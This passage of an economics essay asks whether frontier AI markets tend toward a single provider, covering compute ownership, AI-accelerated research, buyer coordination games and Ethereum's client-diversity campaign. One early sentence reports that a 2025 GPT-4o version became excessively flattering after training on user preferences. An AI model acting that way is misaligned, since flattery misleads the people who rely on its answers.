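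Goldstein and Salib think the data argument is out of date. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more text written by people. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Success depends on engineers designing good problems and virtual training environments, so having more users doesn't help much. Too much training on users' preferences can even do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

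Market history so far supports Goldstein and Salib's view that user data currently matters little. ChatGPT had by far the largest audience and should have gained the most from user data, yet OpenAI lost its lead among businesses to Anthropic, which has a much smaller consumer product. User data could become important again. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do.

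Money may be more likely than data to favour a single provider. Todd describes a loop in which better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. Reinforcement learning could strengthen this loop, since practice environments and millions of attempts also cost money. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects this to help it secure a larger share of the world's compute. Anthropic has already agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI, which was behind in AI sales, is thus renting out much of its hardware to one of the leaders, although it is also expanding Colossus 2.

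This loop is easier to break than a network effect like Facebook's, because investors can fund a challenger but can't supply the friends who draw people to Facebook. Goldstein and Salib call Google the obvious candidate for an AI monopoly in 2017, when it had the money, the data centres and the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Investors still backed OpenAI and Anthropic, and both overtook Google. But if investors decided that the runner-up could no longer catch up, it could lose its funding just when it most needed to spend.

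### Can followers catch up cheaply?

Goldstein and Salib rely most on fast followers, developers that match the frontier some months later at much lower cost. They give two reasons to expect fast followers to keep appearing.

Better techniques reduce the cost of reaching any given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that this cost halves every eight months. Suppose that the leader also triples its training budget every year. Last year's best model then cost the leader one third of its current budget. After a year of better techniques, a follower can reproduce that model for 2^(−12/8), or about 35%, of what the leader originally paid. The follower therefore needs only 0.33 × 0.35, or about 12%, of the leader's current budget.

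Second, extra compute brings diminishing returns. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would therefore have an error about 12% higher (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12).

Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million training GPT-4. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained V3, a clearly better model, for just over $5 million. Critics replied that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research needed to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that other developers can now repeat DeepSeek's method for about $5 million.

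That answer works because DeepSeek published its method. A follower that has to rediscover the leader's techniques can't count on the 35% in the calculation above. If it learned nothing new, it would need a third of the leader's budget instead of an eighth.

A small difference in prediction error can also make a large difference in usefulness, because a model that completes a long programming job is worth much more than one that fails near the end. Businesses seem willing to pay for that difference, since Anthropic's share of their API spending rose in 2026 despite its high prices. Fast followers make last year's capability cheap, which limits how long anyone can charge a monopoly price for it, but they don't provide a second source for tasks that only this year's best models can do.

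Goldstein and Salib see some benefit in that temporary advantage. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on innovation and growth. A monopolist has little reason to improve, as Arrow argued, but a company whose profits disappear immediately can't recover the cost of its research, so innovation should be fastest somewhere in between. Goldstein and Salib think the current market, with about four companies at the frontier and followers close behind, may be near that point. They would leave the market alone for now, even if it turned out to be a natural monopoly, and they particularly oppose price regulation.

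This argument supports having a few providers, not just one. It also suggests a limit on how much buyers should help a struggling provider. If they paid it the same however bad its models were, it would have less reason to improve, and companies with better models would earn less from those models.

### Who owns the compute, and who uses it

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud services, but a frontier provider depends on both. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed.

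OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use. Google, which owns DeepMind, has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it rents out much of that and uses some for other products. Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute the main US developers used at the end of 2025 therefore differ considerably from its ownership figures. The last column compares the usage estimates with a world total of about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

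| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range (million) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Epoch AI gives OpenAI's share as 10–15% because nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold by then were already running. If installation took longer than Epoch AI assumes, the world total in use could have been nearer 12 million. The five developers together probably used less than half of the total.

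Compute was also spread more evenly than sales. The HHI concentration index was about 2,200 for these five companies' compute, equivalent to four and a half equal-sized firms, compared with at least 2,770 for business API spending in the same year. At the end of 2025, at least five US companies had enough hardware to be serious competitors, and two of them had never set a capability record. Meta probably had nearly as much compute as Anthropic but had achieved much less with it.

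The leaders' shares of the world's compute have been growing since then. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world's roughly tripled, so its share rose by about half. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's compute was probably growing even faster, though it has less data on Anthropic. Anthropic's compute spending reportedly rose from around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5–6 gigawatts of data centres by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 for OpenAI and perhaps 1.4 for Anthropic a year earlier.

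In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

They can't keep that up for long, because they would run out of other people's compute to take over. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips, and total investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Smaller developers might suffer first, because the price of an hour of chip time rose by about 30% in 2026 and a company with little revenue finds that harder to absorb. But even the 80% scenario includes two companies, and these figures don't indicate which of them would beat the other.

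Renting compute also makes it easier to enter the market, since a new developer doesn't have to build its own data centres. Google and Amazon both supply Anthropic and OpenAI. Cloud companies have a commercial reason to want more than one large customer, because a sole frontier provider could play them off against each other. But the cloud companies' interests don't always match their customers', and Google competes with the companies it supplies.

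### Are algorithms more important than hardware?

A developer can improve its models by using more compute or by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, though he still considers compute extremely important for research.

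By a rough calculation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations has become small relative to Anthropic's resources. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a typical training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the run would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost around $210 million, assuming $3 per chip-hour. That is only 3–4% of what Anthropic reportedly spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's entire stock of compute at the end of 2025 could have completed the run in two and a half days.

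Anthropic's statement that most of its Claude models this year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs leaves room for exceptions, possibly including its best models. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more. Anthropic may also train more efficiently than its peers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company believes it does but can't see their data, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

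If Kaplan is right, the price of a final training run is a weak barrier to entry, because many companies could raise $210 million. That helps Goldstein and Salib's case. But it also means the value lies in knowing how to train a good model so cheaply. That knowledge takes a large research budget to acquire, and a company can keep it secret. Meta's record is some evidence for this, since the company had plenty of chips and never led.

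A rival that learned the secret might not be able to use it. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements work better at larger scale. In a made-up example, a technique multiplies the efficiency of a small training run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. Google could exploit a leaked idea of this kind much better than a start-up could.

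### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest case for a lasting lead is that better models help their developer do research faster. That research leads to a still better model, which speeds up the next round. A rival with a weaker model gets less help and could fall further behind each round, even if it has as much money.

The best public evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

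Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on METR's main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is quite uncertain, and other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

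To double the pace of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. More training compute would have improved the models anyway, so algorithms alone must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is

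pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Unless compute grows faster, labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so doubling the pace takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because researchers use up the easier ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of twelve times.

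This square-root relationship also limits how far a lead can grow. If AI made researchers 100 times as productive but experiment compute stayed the same, algorithms would improve only ten times as fast. A rival with equally good AI but a quarter of the compute would progress half as fast as the leader, so compute remains important even if algorithms produce most of the gains.

Whether the gap keeps growing depends on whether rivals get the same speed-up. If one company doubled the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and the others didn't, it would gain an extra 14 points on them every year. If everyone doubled it, a follower could stay six months behind, but that delay would mean a gap of 14 points instead of seven, which would make its model a poorer substitute for customers.

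So far, Anthropic doesn't seem to be the only company speeding up. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text also shows remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. OpenAI's best model was level with Anthropic's in both October and November 2026. If the two had been level a year earlier and only Anthropic had doubled its pace, Anthropic would have been well ahead by then. Anthropic had never held the capability record before June, so some of its faster progress was catching up.

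Public scores may hide a larger gap, because companies use new models internally before they release them. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is easier to see when the data includes unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) Outsiders can't tell how far ahead any company's internal models are.

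### What could close the gap

Ideas leak between AI developers, and Anthropic clearly worries about this. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish also says that disclosing the company's training compute puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Sometimes a rival needs very little information, because knowing that an approach works saves it from testing many that don't. Leading developers can slow the spread of ideas by publishing less, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both just published data on how their models improved over time, as part of a discussion about slowing down frontier development.

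Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later started xAI. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months. Hiring doesn't guarantee success, however. Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025 but does not yet have the best model. Hiring may also become less useful as AI does more of the research, because departing employees can't take the company's models with them.

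A company that sells access to its best model to everyone also lets competitors use it for their research. It could prevent this by keeping the model for its own researchers, but it would then give up the sales revenue that pays for compute. A company with enough money from investors or older models might accept that. Customers would then have little influence over the company's lead, because they couldn't reduce their purchases of a model it didn't sell.

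Limits on compute could help the followers too. If the leader's AI produces ideas faster than its chips can test them, progress slows, and a rival with plenty of chips, such as Google, has time to catch up. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra expects that AI must keep increasing researchers' productivity just to maintain the faster pace. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so its competitors can't check whether they have time to catch up.

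## When will buyers keep a second supplier alive of their own accord?

Buyers will keep a second supplier in business if using it is worth more to each of them than the price. If that is true only when enough others use it too, it may be enough for buyers to expect each other to do so. But if a buyer would lose money even when its own purchase saves the supplier, expectations won't help, and somebody has to reward the buyers who contribute or penalise those who don't.

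### Who benefits from a second supplier

A company choosing an AI model usually wants the best one for its work. It also wants a good alternative to exist, to keep prices down and to serve as a fallback. That alternative is partly a public good, since every buyer benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to provide such goods because self-interested members won't act for their common benefit without coercion or some separate incentive, even if they all agree on the goal. A typical buyer's spending barely affects whether the second supplier survives, so the buyer picks the better model and hopes that others will support the weaker one.

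Some of the benefit goes to the buyer itself, though. Farrell and Klemperer point out in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) that a buyer who learns to use another supplier creates more competition for its future business. If suppliers negotiate prices with each customer, the buyer keeps the resulting discount. If they charge everyone the same price, other customers gain too, so buyers may switch less than would be best for them as a group. AI companies publish prices for most customers and negotiate contracts with large ones.

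### A game with 100 buyers

Suppose a market has 100 equal buyers and a leading supplier that is in no danger of failing. A second supplier needs 20 customers to survive, and using it costs each of them 0.1 in extra fees, engineering work and lost quality. (If the unit is $1 million a year, that's $100,000.) If the second supplier survives, every buyer gains v, including those who never paid. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed games of this type in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*.

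Whether a buyer should pay depends on how many of the other 99 do.

| Other buyers who pay | Net gain from paying | If v = 0.05 | If v = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or fewer | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Exactly 19 | v − 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 20 or more | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If survival is worth 0.05 to each of the 100 buyers, the group would gain 100 × 0.05 = 5, and the 20 customers needed would spend 20 × 0.1 = 2. Yet nobody pays, because even if nineteen others promised to, the twentieth customer would spend 0.1 to save the supplier and gain only 0.05.

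If the second supplier's survival is worth 0.15 to each buyer, two outcomes are stable, one where nobody pays and one where exactly twenty buyers pay. A buyer who pays alone loses 0.1 and the supplier still fails. When exactly twenty are paying, a buyer who stopped would save 0.1 but lose the 0.15, because the supplier would fail. A norm can move the group from zero to twenty by giving each of the twenty good reason to expect the other nineteen to pay.

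Using two suppliers at once, known as multi-homing, may also protect a buyer directly, for instance by keeping its service running through an outage. Call the value of that protection r. The buyer's net cost is then 0.1 − r, and there are three cases:

- If r is more than 0.1, buyers use both suppliers anyway and no norm is needed.
- If 0.1 − r is positive but less than v, shared expectations can be enough.
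- If 0.1 − r is more than v, the supplier needs enforcement or a subsidy.

Private protection can therefore help a lot even if it doesn't cover the whole cost. At v = 0.05 and r = 0.06, the twentieth customer gains 0.05 + 0.06 − 0.1 = 0.01, so a norm that was hopeless before could now work.

### What a norm has to settle

Even when expectations are enough to keep a second supplier alive, somebody has to decide who pays. At v = 0.15, the twenty customers who pay each gain a net 0.05, while the other eighty each gain 0.15 without paying, so every customer would rather be one of the eighty.

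Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study what happens if nothing distinguishes the buyers who should pay, so that each of them pays with the same probability p. A buyer's contribution matters only if exactly 19 of the other 99 contribute, which has probability

C(99, 19) × p¹⁹ × (1 − p)⁸⁰

where C(99, 19) is the number of ways to choose 19 buyers from 99. Whatever the value of p, this never exceeds about 10%. The expected gain from paying is thus at most 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, far below the cost of 0.1, and nobody pays. Survival would have to be worth nearly 1 to each buyer, almost ten times the cost, before this kind of uncoordinated support could last. A norm that "the industry" should support a second supplier is probably too vague. It would work better if it named the buyers responsible, such as the largest companies or public agencies.

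Buyers could also make conditional pledges, each promising to use the second supplier only if nineteen others do. This removes the risk of paying for a supplier that fails anyway. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that refunding contributions after a failure can increase the expected number of contributors. Olson was sceptical of pledges because a buyer who expects enough others to sign has no reason to sign, and if every signature is essential, each buyer can hold out for a bribe. In the experiments in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010), groups often failed to coordinate at a range of thresholds and refund rates.

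With exactly twenty customers, the supplier also fails if one of them goes bankrupt, and the other nineteen have paid for nothing. Twenty-five would be safer, but then no single customer is essential, and each could save 0.1 by leaving. Keeping extra customers therefore requires some private benefit for staying or penalty for leaving, even when the supplier's survival is worth 0.15 to each customer.

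Real buyers aren't identical. Some would add a second provider on its merits, while others would wait until ten or fifty of their peers had done it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called these numbers thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts a riot, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 join. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person riots alone.

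If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share taking part at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and participation stops growing where F(r) = r. A survey showing that most buyers like the idea of several AI providers therefore reveals little about how many will act on it. A campaign might achieve more by persuading the few buyers who would set off the others than by raising average enthusiasm.

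### Rewards, penalties and large buyers

When survival is worth only 0.05 and there is no private protection, each of the twenty customers needs a subsidy of a little over 0.05 to make paying worthwhile. The total is about 1, or 0.01 from each of the 100 buyers. The group would benefit, but every buyer would still prefer the others to fund it.

Olson's remedy was "selective incentives", which are rewards that go only to people who contribute, or penalties that fall only on those who don't. For example, a second AI provider could reserve computing capacity for its existing customers in case the market leader has an outage. Companies that had never paid it would have to wait. Part of the benefit of having a second provider would then go only to its customers.

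Large buyers may not need an outside incentive. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone. Keeping the second supplier alive costs 2 in total, so at v = 0.05 a buyer as large as 41 ordinary ones would gain 2.05 and could pay for it alone. At v = 0.15, a buyer as large as 14 would be enough. Since a small share of businesses provides most of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, a few companies might be able to organise this among themselves, and smaller customers would get much of the benefit for free. Farrell and Klemperer note that a large buyer's choice shifts other buyers' incentives more than a small one's does, which can lead others to follow.

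Penalties can be informal. If the embarrassment of refusing to help is worse for a company than a loss of 0.05, all twenty customers will stay even at v = 0.05. But somebody has to notice the refusal and complain, and everyone benefits from that work whether or not they help.

People contribute to public goods more often than Olson's theory predicts. Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, reviews experiments in which people divide money between themselves and a common fund. They typically put 40–60% into the fund in the first round. Contributions then fall, and over 70% of people give nothing in a final round announced in advance. Many people are what she calls conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as enough others do. Some will also spend their own money to punish those who don't. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports that groups of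 up to 100 people still managed to provide a public good, even though each person's contribution made almost no difference. A company's purchasing department may be less generous, since it has to justify paying more for a worse model.

Ostrom also studied farmers and fishers who had managed shared water or fish stocks for generations. The lasting groups had clear membership, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and increased for repeat offenders. AI buyers could copy some of this by publishing how they split their spending between suppliers. Expulsion, the final penalty, would be harder to copy, because nobody can shut a company out of the lower prices that competition brings. AI buyers would also face a lot of rapid technological change, which Ostrom lists among the threats to such groups.

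### If the second supplier falls behind

Buyers may give up more by choosing the second supplier as its other customers leave. The clearest case is a product with network effects, which becomes more useful to each user as more people use it (Katz and Shapiro, 1985, *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*).

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows how this can tip a market. Two kinds of buyers arrive in random order, one preferring technology A and the other B, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose the second kind prefers B by 5 points and each adoption adds 0.1 points to a technology's value. Once A is more than 50 adopters ahead, even those buyers choose A, and B never wins another customer. Early chance can therefore decide which technology wins, and the winner need not be the better one. The published version,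 *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily reverse the result.

AI customers can switch providers later, unlike the buyers in Arthur's model. User data also seems to give AI companies little advantage at present. The more likely danger is that a provider with few customers can't afford to keep its models competitive. If using it comes to leave a customer 0.2 worse off instead of 0.1, while its survival is still worth 0.15, even the twentieth customer would lose by staying, and a norm that used to keep the provider alive would fail.

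Differences in what suppliers are good at can slow a market's shift to a single supplier. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* describes experiments in which each of two platforms paid one type of player more than the other. Markets stopped tipping only when this difference substantially outweighed the better platform's advantage in quality. An AI model that is slightly better at mathematics may therefore not keep many customers if it's much worse at everything else.

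The number of customers a supplier needs can also change. That number is roughly the supplier's fixed cost divided by its gross profit per customer. If fixed cost triples with each generation of models while profit per customer doubles, the number grows by half each time.

| Model generation | Customers needed | Total cost to them | Group's net gain if v = 0.05 | Group's net gain if v = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
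| 1 | 20 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 45 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 68 | 6.8 | −1.8 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 102 | More buyers than exist | – | – |

At v = 0.05 the supplier stops being worth saving in the fourth generation. At v = 0.15 it remains worth saving until the fifth, when even all 100 buyers couldn't keep it going. But coordination could fail much earlier. When the number of buyers needed rises from 20 to 30, the first 20 are paying for a supplier that will fail unless ten more join quickly. They have good reason to quit, so the norm holds only if more buyers join with every generation.

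Buyers would rarely know the exact number either. McBride (2003) finds in a theoretical model that slightly more uncertainty about the threshold increases participation when people value the good highly, but reduces it when they don't. So uncertainty could help a supplier whose survival matters a lot to each buyer.

The required number of customers stays at 20 if profit per customer triples along with the fixed cost. OpenAI's revenue has recently grown at least as fast as its spending on compute, so the table shows what could happen if sales growth slowed before spending growth did.

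### Five conditions for comparing other cases

Four older technologies offer evidence on whether voluntary coordination works: the client programs that run the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, the browser engines that display web pages, the root servers of the internet's domain name system (DNS), and internet standards. We can compare them on five points drawn from the game.

The cost of keeping a second supplier in business largely determines how many buyers have to cooperate and whether they gain anything as a group. Software that a small team can maintain may need only a few supporters, but a frontier AI provider needs billions of dollars a year.

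A private penalty for joining the majority gives people a selfish reason to choose something else. In the game, this penalty is the protection r, and if it's large enough, nobody needs to cooperate. Ethereum is the clearest case, because participants can lose money under its rules when they run the same faulty software as most of the network.

The 0.1 that each buyer loses by using the second supplier includes switching costs, meaning the money, time and quality lost by changing provider. Interchangeability reduces this loss, but two products that behave identically, faults included, offer little protection against each other's failures. Buyers would do best with models that are easy to swap but fail at different times and have different strengths.

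Buyers who can see market shares know whether the second supplier has five customers or nineteen. If they can also see who is contributing, they know whom to thank or criticise. Olson accepted that such publicity could keep a group's effort from collapsing, though he knew of no group that had achieved much beyond better information. Visibility can also hurt the second supplier, because customers who see it shrinking may leave before it fails. Farrell and Klemperer describe how expectations become self-fulfilling under network effects.

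A supplier with income from advertising, donations, a profitable parent company or a public budget needs fewer paying customers, or none. It then depends on whoever provides that money, and can fail if they stop providing it, however many people use its product.

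## What did Ethereum's campaign for client diversity achieve?

Ethereum, the network behind the cryptocurrency ether (ETH), runs on several competing programs, and its developers and users have spent years trying to stop any one of them from dominating. Their clearest success was with Geth, the leading program for processing transactions, whose share fell from about 84% in January 2024 to about 41% by October 2025. The campaign had much less effect on Lighthouse, which does a different job and now runs on roughly half the network. Ethereum's operators were easier to persuade than AI buyers are likely to be, because the alternative programs are free and the network's rules heavily penalize some failures that many operators share.

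### One rulebook, several programs

Ethereum records transactions in batches called blocks, which validators have proposed and voted on since September 2022. A validator is an account whose owner has locked up at least 32 ether as a deposit called a stake and earns a few percent a year on it. The owner loses some of the stake if the validator goes offline or breaks the rules. Large operators run thousands of validators each. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, had almost 15% of all validators in early 2024, according to DL News' *A bug in top Ethereum software could be catastrophic*. Lido, a service that pools customers' ether, spreads it across dozens of operators.

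Every validator needs two programs, called clients. An execution client, such as Geth, Nethermind or Besu, processes transactions, and a consensus client, such as Lighthouse or Prysm, handles the voting. Separate teams write these programs from one public specification, so any execution client should work with any consensus client.

Writing the same program several times is expensive, and Feist, a researcher at the non-profit Ethereum Foundation, knew of no other blockchain that had seriously tried it. Feist's *Run the majority client at your own peril* (2022) justifies the expense with the example of a bug that lets someone create unlimited ether. If everyone runs the same client, the whole network accepts the counterfeit ether, and the thief may need only minutes to sell it. With several clients, those without the bug reject the block containing it. Either that block disappears or the network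 visibly splits, so exchanges at least know to stop taking deposits.

Something similar happened in 2016, when attackers found a way to make Geth perform a slow disk operation tens of thousands of times per block. Other clients didn't have the flaw and kept the network running while Geth's developers fixed it, according to *Client diversity* on Ethereum's website.

### What a faulty client does

A block becomes final, meaning practically irreversible, once validators holding two thirds of the total stake vote for it. The damage from a bug therefore depends on how much of the stake uses the faulty client.

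If fewer than one third of validators run a faulty client, the others can still finalise blocks. Those running the faulty client lose roughly what they would have earned while they were offline, and most users notice nothing.

If a client with between one third and two thirds of the stake crashes, finality stops, so users can't be sure that recent transactions will stand. A bug that makes the client accept an invalid block is less serious if the client has under half the stake, because the correct chain gets more votes and the faulty clients follow it. If the client has more than half, the invalid chain gets more votes and the network splits in two. Feist expects developers to repair such a split within about a day, at a cost of less than 1% of the affected stake.

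If more than two thirds of validators use a faulty client, they can finalise an invalid chain by themselves, possibly within 13 minutes, according to eth2book.info's *Diversity*. Even after the bug is fixed, they can't simply move to the correct chain, because Ethereum punishes any validator that helps to finalise two conflicting chains. They have to wait while the correct chain drains their stake for not taking part. Developers could instead change all the other clients to accept the invalid block, but that would penalise people who had done nothing wrong, and for many bugs it wouldn't work.

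### What an offline validator loses

When Ethereum has gone more than four epochs (periods of 6.4 minutes) without finalising anything, it starts an "inactivity leak". eth2book.info's *Inactivity leak* gives the constants. Each epoch adds 4 to an offline validator's score, and the validator then loses

score × balance / (4 × 2²⁴)

After t epochs the score is 4t, so the loss in that epoch is t × balance / 2²⁴. If B is the balance and B₀ its starting value, treating the change as continuous gives

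dB/dt = −tB/2²⁴, which means B(t) = B₀ × e^(−t²/2²⁵)

There are 225 epochs in a day.

| Time offline during a leak | Share of stake lost | Loss from 32 ETH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.15% | 0.05 ETH |
| 7 days | 7% | 2.3 ETH |
| 18.2 days | 39% | 12.6 ETH |
| 30 days | 74% | 23.8 ETH |
| 40 days | 91% | 29.1 ETH |

Actual losses differ slightly because the protocol adjusts balances in steps. It also expels validators once they have lost about half their stake, which takes nearly three weeks, but they keep losing ether while they queue to leave. If the chain is finalising normally, 40 days offline costs only 0.4%, according to Lachlan Feeney of the infrastructure company Labrys in FXStreet's *Geth Ethereum network share falls 5% after fears raised*.

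Trapped validators keep losing stake until they hold only a third of what remains. If they started with a share s of the total, each of them keeps

(1 − s) / 2s

At a 70% share, they lose 79%, which is Feist's figure. At Geth's 84%, they would have lost 90%, and by the formula above that would have taken about 40 days.

A second penalty applies to validators that sign contradictory votes, and it also grows with the number of offenders. Feist calculates that under the rules planned in 2022, a bug that made validators sign such votes would cost users of a client with 10% of the stake about 30% of their deposits, and users of a client with a third or more their whole deposits. He considers this kind of bug extremely unlikely because the code that prevents it is small and simple.

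An operator has a selfish reason to switch clients when the expected loss it avoids is larger than the income it gives up. Suppose an alternative client earns 2% less than the normal return of 3.5% a year, so switching costs the operator 0.07% of its stake annually. If its current client has more than two thirds of all stake and a disaster would cost the operator 90% of its own, switching is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 0.07/90, or about 1 in 1,300 a year. If the current client has less than two thirds and the likely loss is 1%, the chance would have to be above 7% a year. Ethereum's penalties therefore give operators a strong reason to get a client below two thirds but little reason to go further, although the network is safest when every client is below one third.

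### From Prysm to Geth

The earlier campaign concerned Prysm, the consensus client that most early validators chose. In 2021, CryptoSlate's *Ethereum's client diversity* questioned whether Ethereum could safely move to validators while more than two thirds of the stake ran on Prysm. In January 2022 the share was still about 68%. The Ethereum Foundation's Danny Ryan reported no progress in six months, despite new public estimates of each client's share. In *Finalized no. 33*, Ryan (2022) told readers to "be selfish" and run a minority client. Feist made the financial argument for doing so at length that March.

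By May 2023 Prysm's share had fallen to 33%, according to *Mainnet postmortems*, a set of incident reports from Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm. It is hard to say how much of the fall these appeals caused.

The first real inactivity leak also happened that month. On 11 and 12 May, a large number of outdated votes overloaded Prysm and another client, Teku, and participation fell as low as 30.7%. Lighthouse discarded the votes and kept running. The chain recovered by itself both times, and Offchain Labs estimates the leak penalties at just 28 ETH across the network.

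Geth came to dominate in a different way. It once shared the market about equally with a client called Parity, according to an Ethereum developer in Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug*. Then a flaw in wallet software from the company behind Parity froze about 500,000 ETH, and the company later stopped developing the client. Newer rivals took years to match Geth's performance. Coinbase said Geth was the only client that had met its technical requirements since it began offering staking in 2020.

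In January 2024, Besu and Nethermind each had a bug that knocked their users offline. Nethermind's, on 21 January, affected 8% of validators and took about four hours to fix. Figment's *Navigating the Nethermind Execution Client Issue* puts validator participation during the outage at around 90%, more than enough to keep finalising blocks. But people started asking what would have happened if the bug had been in Geth, which 84% of validators used.

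Campaigners also appealed to individual companies. Coinbase, Binance and Kraken all relied entirely on Geth, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. After users urged it to act, Coinbase promised to assess alternatives and report back within about a month. Allnodes moved all 23,895 of its validators to Besu, and another operator, P2P, also switched. Geth's estimated share fell from 84% on 22 January to 78.8% the next day, and to 72% by early February. Nethermind's share rose from about 8% to 14% between 22 and 23 January, even though the client had just failed.

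DL News reported that Binance and Bitcoin Suisse still used only Geth and had announced no plans to change. Coinbase followed through, and ETH Daily's *Ethereum Client Diversity Improves* lists it among the operators whose moves away from Geth brought its share below 60% later in 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, Coinbase ran 39% of its validators on Nethermind, 33% on a newer client called Reth and 28% on Geth, according to its *Ethereum Validator Performance Report Q2 2026*.

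### How reliable are the market shares?

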